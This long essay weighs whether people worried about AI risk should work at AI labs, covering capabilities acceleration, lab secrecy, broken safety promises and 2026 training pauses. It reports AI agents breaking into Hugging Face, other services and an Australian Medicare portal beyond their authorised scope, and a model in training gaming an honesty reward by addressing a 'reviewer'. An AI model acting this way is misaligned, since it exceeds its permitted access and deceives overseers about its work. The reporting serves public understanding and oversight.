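Most jobs at a lab bring powerful AI closer, and the question is by how much. 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take work that advances capabilities, and published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent thought the harm was tiny, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000. The respondent thought that having another worried person in the field would probably benefit safety by much more.

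Conference attendance is an odd way to measure how much one employee matters. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* puts attendance in 2025 at 29,000, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts over 25,000 submitted papers. The conference's growth hardly means that an engineer at OpenAI now matters far less than in 2021. Many people who submit papers work on subjects with little bearing on AGI, while some of the engineers behind the largest training runs publish nothing. A better denominator would count only the people working on current bottlenecks in progress towards AGI, weighted by how much they contribute. Another respondent said that AI talent is extremely concentrated, and that top researchers and engineers are individually responsible for large amounts of progress.

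The choice of denominator makes a large difference. The next table assumes that AGI is five years away, that progress is proportional to research effort, and that a year's delay would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 units. These numbers are invented.

| Capabilities researcher | Share of the effort | AGI arrives sooner by | Harm in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 6,000 equals | 1/6,000 | 7 hours | 0.8 |
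| One of 500 equals | 1/500 | 3.7 days | 10 |
| One of 500, ten times as productive as average | 1/50 | 5 weeks | 100 |

The last column probably overstates the harm, because progress also depends on chips, and colleagues or rivals would have found many of the same improvements soon afterwards. It also doesn't yet subtract the effect the next hire would have had. But 1/6,000 is clearly not a safe default for a star researcher at a leading lab. A third respondent warned that anyone with a brilliant idea that would bring AGI six months closer should probably keep it from their employer.

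The defender of the 1/6,000 figure is right that safety is a much smaller field, so one more person is a larger share of it. In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, Boris the Brave (2025) guessed that half a dozen, or 0.1 percent, of the main conference's posters were about safety. That undercounts the field, since a lot of safety research appears elsewhere, but safety is still much smaller.

The respondents also disagreed about how much a lost day matters. The respondent who made the 1/6,000 argument thought that reaching AGI a little sooner matters much less for safety than being better prepared for the critical period. Another replied, in effect, that some alignment problems take a fixed number of years. If a problem takes ten years even with an AGI available to study, and humanity has only five before someone builds a lethal system, people need to start early, and every lost year hurts. 80,000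 Hours raises the possibility that slower progress now would let computing power accumulate, so that AI would improve more suddenly later and leave less time to react. In that case the harm in the table would be smaller, or some acceleration today could even help.

### Safety research that sells

The best-known dispute over whether safety work backfired concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This turned language models that had mostly continued whatever text they received into assistants that follow instructions. 80,000 Hours notes that the technique has helped people control models and that many regard it as alignment research, but that it has also arguably sped up the whole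 field.

People disagree partly about what would have happened without the technique. If companies would have found another way to make models follow instructions within a few months, the inventors deserve little blame for the acceleration and little credit for the safety. People also disagree about whether the technique will help with the systems that matter most, because it relies on people to judge answers, and they may be unable to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are.

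One respondent in *Anonymous advice* partly defended aligning language models, on the grounds that it makes them more useful without giving them a much better understanding of the world. Many people see that understanding as a main source of the danger. But the same respondent counted work that encourages others to invest in AI as a form of acceleration, so a technique that is harmless in itself could still do damage by making AI profitable. Nobody can know how the past few years would have gone without it, and 80,000 Hours says it is very controversial which alignment research has lowered the risk overall.

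Nanda doesn't think usefulness counts against safety work. He argues that safety research aims to make models do what people want, which is commercially valuable, so safety work that has no prospect of improving a model is probably bad. He makes an exception for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. He would ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. When Wiblin objected that companies would do profitable safety work anyway, Nanda answered that they would do it late and in a hurry, using whatever method was most familiar.

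This is reasonable, but it makes acceleration difficult to avoid. According to Nanda, a measure gets into Gemini more easily when colleagues want it for commercial reasons. The safety projects most likely to be adopted are therefore also likely to make the product more attractive, and a researcher who counts the safety benefit has to count the commercial effect too.

### Rivals and outside organisations

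A careful lab with a better product may also push its competitors to go faster. Karnofsky thinks people exaggerate this effect. He thinks many of the companies in the race don't want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the danger or because they accept it, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If everyone as worried as he is stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly, mainly because fewer people would be working on capabilities. He thinks the result would be worse overall.

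Karnofsky may be right about how the other companies feel, but a company that would never choose to slow down can still speed up when a rival overtakes it. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, asked whether OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. Both men were giving their judgement of how competitors would behave, and neither had measured it. A safety employee probably adds little to this acceleration, because the effect depends on how much their work improves the product.

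The loss to other organisations may be larger. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes a generation of motivated people joining the same few companies and coming to hold similar views, though most of the promising approaches to AI safety began outside them. If the inventors of AI control, for example, had taken jobs at a lab, they might have spent those years improving somebody else's project.

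Nanda told Wiblin that he had persuaded Josh Engels, a doctoral student in interpretability, to leave his PhD a few years early and join DeepMind. He thought this was the right decision, but admitted that he was "very biased". He also said that PhDs are often better than industry jobs for developing new research agendas, which the field still needs people to do. Engels may well achieve more at DeepMind, but when every lab recruits like this, fewer people are left to start research the labs haven't thought of.

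### The case that lab safety research does net harm

Ellen describes several of these harms in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks safety researchers can't catch up, because they are looking for general ways to contain AI while other engineers keep making it more complex and connecting it to more of the outside world. He also argues that their techniques help the companies sell products, and that their research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas. Managers under competitive pressure can order them to do work they never agreed to do. Their presence also makes the labs look serious about safety, which helps with recruitment and lobbying.

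A representative of 80,000 Hours disagreed, and defended listing even some jobs outside safety on its job board. Another commenter argued that whoever took the job instead would probably be less skilled and less worried. This commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so each employee who argues persuasively that AI could kill everyone makes the company take the idea more seriously. The commenter suggested that such people might even do better to take capabilities roles, since colleagues can more easily dismiss a warning from someone whose whole job is safety.

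Ellen answered that it was a mistake to treat this only as an individual decision. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community might start trying to restrict the labs. He would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs". This is a good argument for an organisation that advises thousands of people, but a much weaker one for a single candidate, who can't start a boycott by quietly declining an offer.

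Ellen's argument depends mostly on his claim that researchers can't catch up. If no method of containing advanced AI can succeed, technical safety research does net harm, because it has almost no benefit to offset the harms he lists. But the research would then be nearly as pointless at a university, so his objection applies to the whole field. Someone who gives the research a modest chance of success still has to weigh that chance against those harms.

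Managers can also reassign people in ways that help safety. By its own account, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. This is a single episode, but it is the reverse of what Ellen feared.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

If employees can make a lab more careful, there should be some sign of it in 2026, when two labs slowed their own work at considerable cost. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to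 Astra* (2026). OpenAI said the new security measures had caused great cost and delays, and estimated that monitoring its models takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Anthropic made similar decisions after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges the training pause much more important than the testing pause, because it plausibly cost far more, and notes that neither company stopped altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had identified their training environments as a source of the problem.

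The slowdown was temporary. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra, a model it had delayed, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. In the company's own tests, Astra stayed within its authorised scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

The break-ins set off the summer pauses. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the Hugging Face attack, before lab employees published their open letter, so the letter didn't cause that first step. The letter may have made a longer pause easier to justify. Clark counted about 1,337 signatories, including senior people from all the major Western labs, and Anthropic mentioned the letter when it explained its own changes. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests that the government hadn't ordered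 the delay. But a company that has just hacked five others also has to think about lawsuits, regulators and customers, and outsiders can't tell how much those worries mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI before it announced the pause. This makes it harder to credit the pause to their influence at the time. But OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was early evidence that Astra, which had taken no part in the break-ins, might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. Some of the people who wrote that framework and ran the tests may since have left.

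The clearest evidence that staff matter comes from two episodes at Anthropic, which the July disclosures can't have caused because both came earlier. In February, staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to a "reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and was piling on disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. They threw away three days of training and started again from an earlier version. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking.

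Commercial motives might have, at least in part, since a model that cheats at its tasks is also a worse product. The effort didn't prevent the later incidents either, though Anthropic suspects that it prevented more serious ones. That guess flatters the company, but the experiment with the 80 flawed environments gives it some support.

Most plausibly, the incidents made managers willing to accept large delays, while earlier work by staff determined what the companies could do with the time. An engineer who had already built a good monitor suddenly became very useful. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to investigate its own models, which is how their break-ins came to light. Karnofsky had hoped that labs would inform the world about the dangers of their models, though he presumably did not mean through incidents like these.

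None of it shows how much a few weeks' delay reduces existential risk. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and said the point was for labs to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios added that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts last.

### When AI does more of the work

AI agents now do some of the work inside the labs. Anthropic says that by April 2026 its use of autonomous agents had outgrown the usual methods of controlling access and monitoring activity. OpenAI expects AI models to drive most security work soon. A candidate who expects to spend several years at a lab therefore can't assume the job will stay the same.

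If Claude can do everything a new engineer does, hiring the engineer is much like buying more chips. Each person then makes less difference, which reduces both the harm a capabilities engineer does and the good a safety researcher does. But if some tasks still need a person, the rest of the work has to wait for those tasks. If AI did a quarter of all tasks instantly and people moved to the other three quarters, an hour of human work would support about a third more research than before. If AI did 90 percent, an hour would support ten times as much as before, until AI could do the remaining tasks too.

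In the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to make a decision about each flagged environment. Some reviewers dismissed real warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Few people would call this job research, but a single careful reviewer could have done a lot of good in it.

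Shah expects AI that speeds up capabilities research to speed up alignment research in much the same way, as long as companies are willing to spend computing power on it. If so, the amount of safety research will increasingly depend on the few people who allocate that computing power, and a new recruit is unlikely to be one of them soon. He is less optimistic that AI will speed up governance, because it takes different skills and people may be reluctant to hand it over to AI. He said that if he had to change careers, working out how to make governance keep up would be one of his top two choices.

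## What counts as ordinary corporate conduct

Nanda called a lab's control over its staff's interviews "a normal company thing". "Normal" could mean at least three things here: that most large companies do it, that the standards of the relevant profession or industry allow it, or that it is harmless.

Conduct that is common in a profession is often not conduct the profession accepts. Exaggerating on a CV is common, but no profession accepts it. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) discusses a case where a profession accepted something that plainly hurt people. In an American murder case that began in 1973, two defence lawyers learned from their client where he had hidden the bodies of two other victims. They kept the secret for months, while some of the victims' parents begged one of the lawyers for information. Most of the legal community supported the two lawyers, because clients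 have to be able to confide in their lawyers.

Nanda seems to have meant "accepted". When Soares objected that restricting interviews helps to mislead the world, Nanda answered that he was asking whether it was a reasonable way for a company to act, not what its net effect was. But he supported his view by describing how large, risk-averse companies usually behave, which shows only that the conduct is common.

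Showing that many companies do something can't establish that it is harmless or right. If every lab told its researchers to lie to government inspectors, a researcher would still have a good reason to turn the job down. However, if nearly every large company restricts interviews, the restriction may reveal little about any one lab.

### Business as a poker game

Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" is the best-known attempt to argue that a business practice is acceptable because it is common. Carr compared business to poker. Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes him as writing that business has "game ethics, different from the ethics of religion". A poker player may bluff a friend out of a good hand, and nobody thinks worse of the player or of poker. Carr thought people should judge business the same way.

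On this view, a lab that wants its researchers to sound cheerful on podcasts is like a card player hiding a weak hand, and a listener who takes the cheerfulness as candid has misunderstood how business is conducted.

A lecture outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's claims about how business works from his claims about what is right. The factual claims include that typical business practices break the rules of ordinary morality, that most business people accept those practices anyway, and that a company that avoids them puts itself at a serious disadvantage. Someone could grant all of this and still think the practices wrong. Carr's conclusion also requires the moral claim that business people's acceptance makes the practices all right, even for people who never chose to take part.

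Strudler's *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* (2023) says that philosophers have mostly rejected Carr's ideas. One common objection is that poker players agree to be bluffed and people in business don't. Strudler accepts that we have no reason to think people generally consent to lies in a negotiation, but defends a small part of Carr's view without relying on consent.

Strudler imagines Puritanical Paolo, who disapproves of lying at poker. Paolo joins a game after announcing that nobody may lie to him, and the other players laugh. Paolo clearly hasn't consented to their bluffs, but he can't reasonably complain about them, because he has assumed the risk. Strudler says a person assumes a risk if they knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to it and it is fair to impose it on them. He uses this idea to defend lies about a reservation price, the worst price a negotiator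 would accept. Someone who haggles over a car knows that "I can't go any lower" may be false.

*Of Dice and Men* raises another objection to the choice of game in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, pointing out that only some games involve bluffing and that business as a whole differs from business as one player sees it. A car dealer who bluffs about the price is making a move in the game. Whether car makers may conceal faulty brakes is a question about which moves society should allow, which a player's skill cannot settle.

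An investor haggling over OpenAI's valuation meets both of Strudler's conditions, but a podcast listener is a harder case. Nanda thinks people should always assume that someone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. If all listeners assumed this, they would knowingly accept the risk of getting a partial picture. But Nanda expected some of his own listeners to draw wrong conclusions, so evidently not all of them do.

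The bigger problem with Carr's argument is fairness. Expecting customers to discount advertising claims seems fair, but it is much harder to defend leaving people with a false impression of whether a technology might kill them, particularly when they have no dealings with the company and cannot opt out. The argument is therefore weakest on the subject that people worried about existential risk care about most.

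### Ordinary firms and hazardous industries

A defender of the labs could say that they resemble other software companies because they have customers, rivals and press offices, and most people use their products to write emails and fix code. A critic could reply that the heads of these companies signed a statement comparing the risks of their technology to those of nuclear war, and that companies handling dangerous things follow stricter rules about information. American nuclear plants have to report certain events to their regulator within hours, and concealing them could be a crime. Drug companies have to report serious unexpected side effects, even if the news hurts sales.

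Russell describes how seriously one nuclear regulator took a fairly small risk. In November 2007, Canadian inspectors found that a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, lacked earthquake-safe backup power for its cooling pumps. Linda Keen, who ran the regulator, kept the reactor shut, although hospitals that depended on it for medical isotopes began to run short. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards allow. Parliament overruled her after a few weeks, and she later lost her post.

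Carlsmith's double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future is at least a hundred times Keen's figure, and the outcome he describes is far worse. The comparison is loose, because Keen assessed a machine that engineers understood well, whereas Carlsmith gave a personal judgement about systems nobody has built yet. But even if he is a hundred times too pessimistic, the probability would still be about as high as the one that kept Chalk River shut. Anyone who broadly shares his view can't consistently treat a lab as an ordinary software company when it comes to information about danger.

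This doesn't mean that everyone at a lab must weigh the fate of the world in every decision. Russell argues that a job can rightly exclude some of the considerations a person would otherwise have to act on. His position is between the view that a role only adds a few reasons to weigh and the view, held by Carr among others, that it comes with its own moral code. He thinks Keen was right to ignore the isotope shortage because her job was nuclear safety and Parliament could weigh the rest.

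Nanda describes a lab's press officers similarly. Their job is roughly to improve the company's image and avoid embarrassment, and nobody expects them to judge whether a danger is important enough that staff should be free to discuss it. Only more senior people could decide that, and they are extremely busy. This is a decent defence of the press officer. But Russell defended Keen partly because Parliament knew about the shortage and weighed it. If nobody senior at the lab ever considers whether a media rule keeps something important from the public, the press officer's narrow focus does damage that Keen's did not.

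So it makes more sense to classify the conduct than the company. A chemical manufacturer may keep its marketing plans as secret as any other firm does, but it may not hide a leak. Four questions help to sort the cases at AI labs:

1. Does the conduct deceive anyone?
2. Does it bind people after they leave?
3. Does it hide information that bears on safety?
4. Does it break a promise that others relied on?

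If the answer to all four is no, the conduct is probably ordinary in every sense Nanda's argument relies on. A yes to any of them doesn't prove the company did wrong, since it may have a good excuse, but "other companies do it too" is then a weak one.

### Permission to speak

The mildest case, which Nanda and Soares argued about, is that researchers need the company's permission to give interviews. Nanda said that they can get away with somewhat bolder remarks by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI that escapes its data centre. He added that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and that hosts have a reason to agree, because they want to interview other people from the same lab.

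Requiring researchers to get permission before speaking to journalists is usually ordinary corporate conduct. The company argues that a journalist can present one researcher's careless remark as the view of the whole firm, and a bank or an airline would say the same. The rule deceives nobody, breaks no promise and ends when the employee leaves. It hides safety information only if the company refuses permission because of what the researcher would say about danger.

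Editing rights are more awkward because they are common among companies, but newspapers usually refuse to let the people they interview approve the finished article. Someone listening to an hour of relaxed conversation may reasonably assume that nobody has cut the uncomfortable parts. The host could fix most of this by mentioning the arrangement at the start. It also matters what the company cuts. Removing a product launch date is routine, but removing a researcher's opinion that the race is reckless withholds what a worried listener would most want to know.

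Soares thought this opinion was different from an employee's views on an unrelated political issue, because many of the field's most eminent people share it and because companies use alignment research to justify continuing the risky work.

Anthropic agreed to much looser terms with Carlsmith, who spent a decent amount of time settling what he could publish before he joined. Anthropic has to approve writing specifically about his work there, for instance on the document that sets out Claude's intended character. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications staff informally updated about what he intended to write on AI.

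None of the four questions counts against this arrangement. Carlsmith published the terms, so readers can judge his later writing with them in mind, and he said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He expected some friction, since colleagues can discourage criticism without any rule, and he would also know things that really are confidential.

His terms are probably more generous than most employees get at large companies. He already had a reputation as a writer, and a graduate applying for a first job couldn't expect the same treatment. But Anthropic agreed to his terms, which weakens the defence that companies have to exert tighter control.

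### Research that stays inside

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, citing seven current and former researchers who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Mora writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the company delayed generative AI papers it considered "strategic" so that rivals such as OpenAI couldn't benefit from them. In 2017 Google had published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models.

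Keeping a valuable invention from competitors is very ordinary corporate conduct. Someone who fears acceleration might welcome it, since a better design spreads more slowly if its inventors don't publish it.

The other claims are more troubling. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weaker than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If a company publishes its flattering results and withholds the rest, each paper can be accurate and the overall picture still false, a problem medical researchers know well from drug trials. And if a paper shows that people can get a widely used model to do something dangerous, blocking the paper hides safety information.

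DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers about security flaws, but gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before publishing. If that is accurate, the practice matches what security researchers consider responsible. Outsiders can't check, because they don't know which papers were never published.

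Weak evidence suggests that DeepMind's researchers care about its tighter publication rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the company now hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12, according to Zeki, which tracks AI talent. Zeki's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But 39 percent of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep a lot of their work secret, so money or better prospects could explain much of the movement.

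OpenAI faced a similar accusation in December 2025, when WIRED reported that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Economist Tom Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that his team was under growing pressure to act as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that they should still discuss hard subjects, but that a company that releases AI also has to help solve the problems it causes.

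Kwon is right that a firm would be shirking if it only published gloomy forecasts about its own product, but it can publish an unwelcome finding and still work on a solution. Oil and tobacco companies also withheld unfavourable research, so the conduct is common, but that shouldn't reassure anyone. These findings concern jobs more than extinction, however, so someone applying the risk test might reasonably give them little weight.

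### Agreements that outlast the job

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI used financial incentives to get them to sign, and that the agreements also barred them from admitting the agreements existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, made the practice widely known by refusing to sign. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. In May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that former employees who didn't sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

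Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released most former employees from the agreements they had signed.

Altman's defence bears on how much the threat hurt people financially, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. The secrecy made this worse, because outsiders may assume that a former safety researcher who says nothing has no complaints, and a rule against mentioning the agreement ensures that nobody corrects them. So the practice deceived people, bound former employees indefinitely, and could have hidden safety problems that only insiders knew about. It also broke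 an understanding that employees had relied on, since many had accepted shares as part of their pay.

American companies often offer extra money to departing staff who agree not to criticise them. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements too, which he thought were bad. A comment made on Anthropic's behalf about the agreements seemed misleading to him, though the commenter later clarified it. Anthropic has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

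At least two of the leading labs therefore used secret agreements of this kind, so a survey limited to AI labs might have classed them as normal. Nanda evidently has a narrower standard in mind, one that covers the media policy but not OpenAI's exit agreements. When Soares cited the attention that Kokotajlo's departure had attracted, Nanda doubted that a researcher who quit over interview rules would attract as much, because he considered those rules a much more reasonable decision by a company.

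### Promises about safety

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. In May 2024 Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

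Altman publicly replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI could also argue that the four years had hardly begun, though that would be more convincing if it had kept the team going.

The company now claims to do better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported Kwon's statement that alignment gets a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power. This could easily exceed the original promise, which was for 20 percent of the much smaller stock OpenAI had in 2023. If that stock had since grown tenfold, for example, the promised amount would be 2 percent of today's total. But the figure depends on what OpenAI counts as alignment. Nanda has pointed out that a company could easily present much of its ordinary training work to policymakers under that name.

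OpenAI's broken promise was ordinary only in the sense that companies often break their word. When managers at other companies cut a promised budget, they usually harm only the people whose project shrinks. OpenAI made its promise in public, as evidence that it took the danger seriously, and researchers may have turned down other jobs because of it. The shortfall also seems harmful by OpenAI's own standards, since the company had said the problem could lead to human extinction.

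Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is harder to judge. Under the policy that replaced its 2023 policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It also promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

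The argument might well be right, and Karnofsky's view that many rivals would be delighted to see Anthropic drop out supports it. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is mostly valuable when stopping would hurt the company. If a company drops the promise once competition makes it hard to keep, the promise was worth much less to its employees and the public than they thought.

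Whether Anthropic broke a promise by changing its pledge to pause depends partly on how it worded and presented the original pledge. Carlsmith discusses an older dispute about whether Anthropic had told early investors that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. He thinks that stating a genuine reluctance, benefiting from having stated it and later giving way is different from breaking a promise. The pledge to pause was much firmer than a reluctance, since Anthropic wrote it down as a commitment. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it announced the change openly.

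Carlsmith wrote before this change, but he was already uneasy about earlier ones. For instance, critics had accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements for protecting models against theft. He hadn't looked into the details and thought the changes might have been reasonable. Still, he took the possibility of such revisions, even when a company follows its own procedure, as a sign of how little anyone can rely on voluntary policies.

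Companies in other industries revise their public commitments similarly. BP, for example, scaled back its plans to cut oil and gas production when those plans became expensive. Anthropic also announced its change openly, which makes it more acceptable than a secret reversal would have been. But someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 partly because of the pledge has a fair complaint, and should reassess the reasoning that led them to join, because the pledge was a reason to expect the company to be careful.

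### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an AI agent by asking it to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

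| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for cybersecurity tip-offs |
| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its portal |

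OpenAI only found the incident in August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so it couldn't have reported it in June. But it then took 29 days to send an email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company at first attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The portal held no individual patients' records, though the agent saw unpublished statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable.

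Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quoted him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported his explanation that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

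This explanation is plausible. A security researcher who notices a hole in a government website is supposed to write to the address for such reports, and OpenAI's staff followed that routine. But the routine is meant for outsiders, and OpenAI's own agent had used the hole to get in, so the company should have alerted the site's operators directly.

The email doesn't seem to have deceived anyone. It explained that a model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password and had read internal files. The harm came from the 29-day delay, during which the Australian government didn't know that its portal had a flaw other intruders could use, or that an AI agent had already exploited it. Both facts are clearly safety information. Late reports of security breaches are common, but Kwon himself didn't claim that this one was acceptable.

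He did say that OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary actions, and that it would support mandatory disclosure because a law would set clear expectations. The company has also begun monitoring models in real time during training, and it told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Unlike nuclear operators and drug companies, AI labs still largely have to set their own deadlines for reporting accidents, so there is hardly any accepted practice for a lab to follow or break in an incident like this one.

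## What ordinary conduct reveals about a company's safety decisions

A media rule that does little harm in itself could still be a clue to how a company would treat a warning from its safety staff. Premise 3 of Nanda's argument is that it is a very poor clue.

### How much a common practice can teach

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to own a bicycle, the ratio is 1, and learning that someone owns a bicycle doesn't change the odds that they smoke.

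Suppose the candidate from the worked example thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the lab would heed its safety staff in a crisis. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 95 percent of labs that would heed their safety staff have a rule controlling what researchers tell the media, and that 98 percent of labs that would ignore them have one too. Out of 1,000 such labs, 600 would heed their staff, and 570 of those have a media rule. Of the 400 that would not, 392 have one. So 570 of the 962 labs with a media rule, or 59 percent, would heed their safety staff. Learning that the lab has such a rule barely changes the candidate's estimate.

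The belief matters because nobody can influence a company that ignores them. The scores for influence, +2 for the candidate and +1 for the next hire, assumed a 60 percent chance that the company would listen, and both rise or fall in proportion to that chance. Everything else in the example was equal for the two people and still cancels, which leaves:

> value of joining = (2 − 1) × (new belief ÷ 0.6)

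At 59 percent, joining is worth 0.99 units instead of 1. A company that ignores advice might ignore research as well, but it would ignore the next hire's research just as much. (If the lab would otherwise leave the post empty, this would matter a lot more.)

Post B, the outside job worth 0.7, becomes the better choice once the belief that the company heeds advice falls below 42 percent. To lower the belief that far, a sign must be slightly more than twice as common among companies that ignore advice as among companies that heed it. The media rule can't be such a sign if 95 percent of the companies that heed advice have one. Even if every company that ignores advice had one too, the ratio would be only 100/95, or about 1.05. So Nanda doesn't need to know much about companies that ignore advice, as long as nearly all those that heed it have a media rule.

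But premise 2 is only that such control is normal for large companies, and most large companies might be careless. If, out of 100 large companies, all 90 careless ones and five of the ten careful ones have a media rule, then 95 percent have it, yet it is twice as common among the careless. That would lower the candidate's belief to 43 percent and the value of joining to 0.71, almost level with post B. To support premise 3, Nanda needs evidence about careful companies in particular, which he didn't offer.

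The lack of a media rule may be a better clue than the presence of one. On the original numbers, 5 percent of companies that heed advice have no media rule, compared with 2 percent of the others, so learning that a lab has no such rule would raise the candidate's belief that it heeds advice to 79 percent. That figure is shaky, though, because it depends on guesses about rare cases.

### Whether a company acts as one

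Nanda's other reason for premise 3 is that different people in a large company make different decisions. Press officers decide whether a researcher may give an interview, engineers decide which safety techniques go into a model, and other people handle security, choose which laws to lobby for, or make the big strategic decisions. Nanda accepted that these groups' behaviour is somewhat correlated, since a chief executive affects all of them, but he thought there was also a lot of noise and inertia. Unless senior people are paying attention, one department can drift a long way from what they would endorse. He added that an employee can learn which parts of the bureaucracy are open to influence.

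Organisation theorists call such an organisation loosely coupled. Karl Weick popularised the term with a 1976 paper on schools, which he discusses in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1989). *Loosely Coupled Organizations Revisited* describes the puzzle behind this research: some complex organisations look highly rational from outside but seem to have surprisingly little control over their employees' work. It assesses the research by looking at schools. For example, a head teacher can announce a new way of teaching fractions, and the teachers may carry on as before.

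An AI lab is probably less loosely organized than a school. A teacher can ignore the class next door, but many teams at a lab work on the same model and must meet the same launch date. In a crisis, senior managers would presumably take over decisions they normally leave to others. This partly supports Nanda's position, because the people deciding then would not be the press officers who wrote the media rule.

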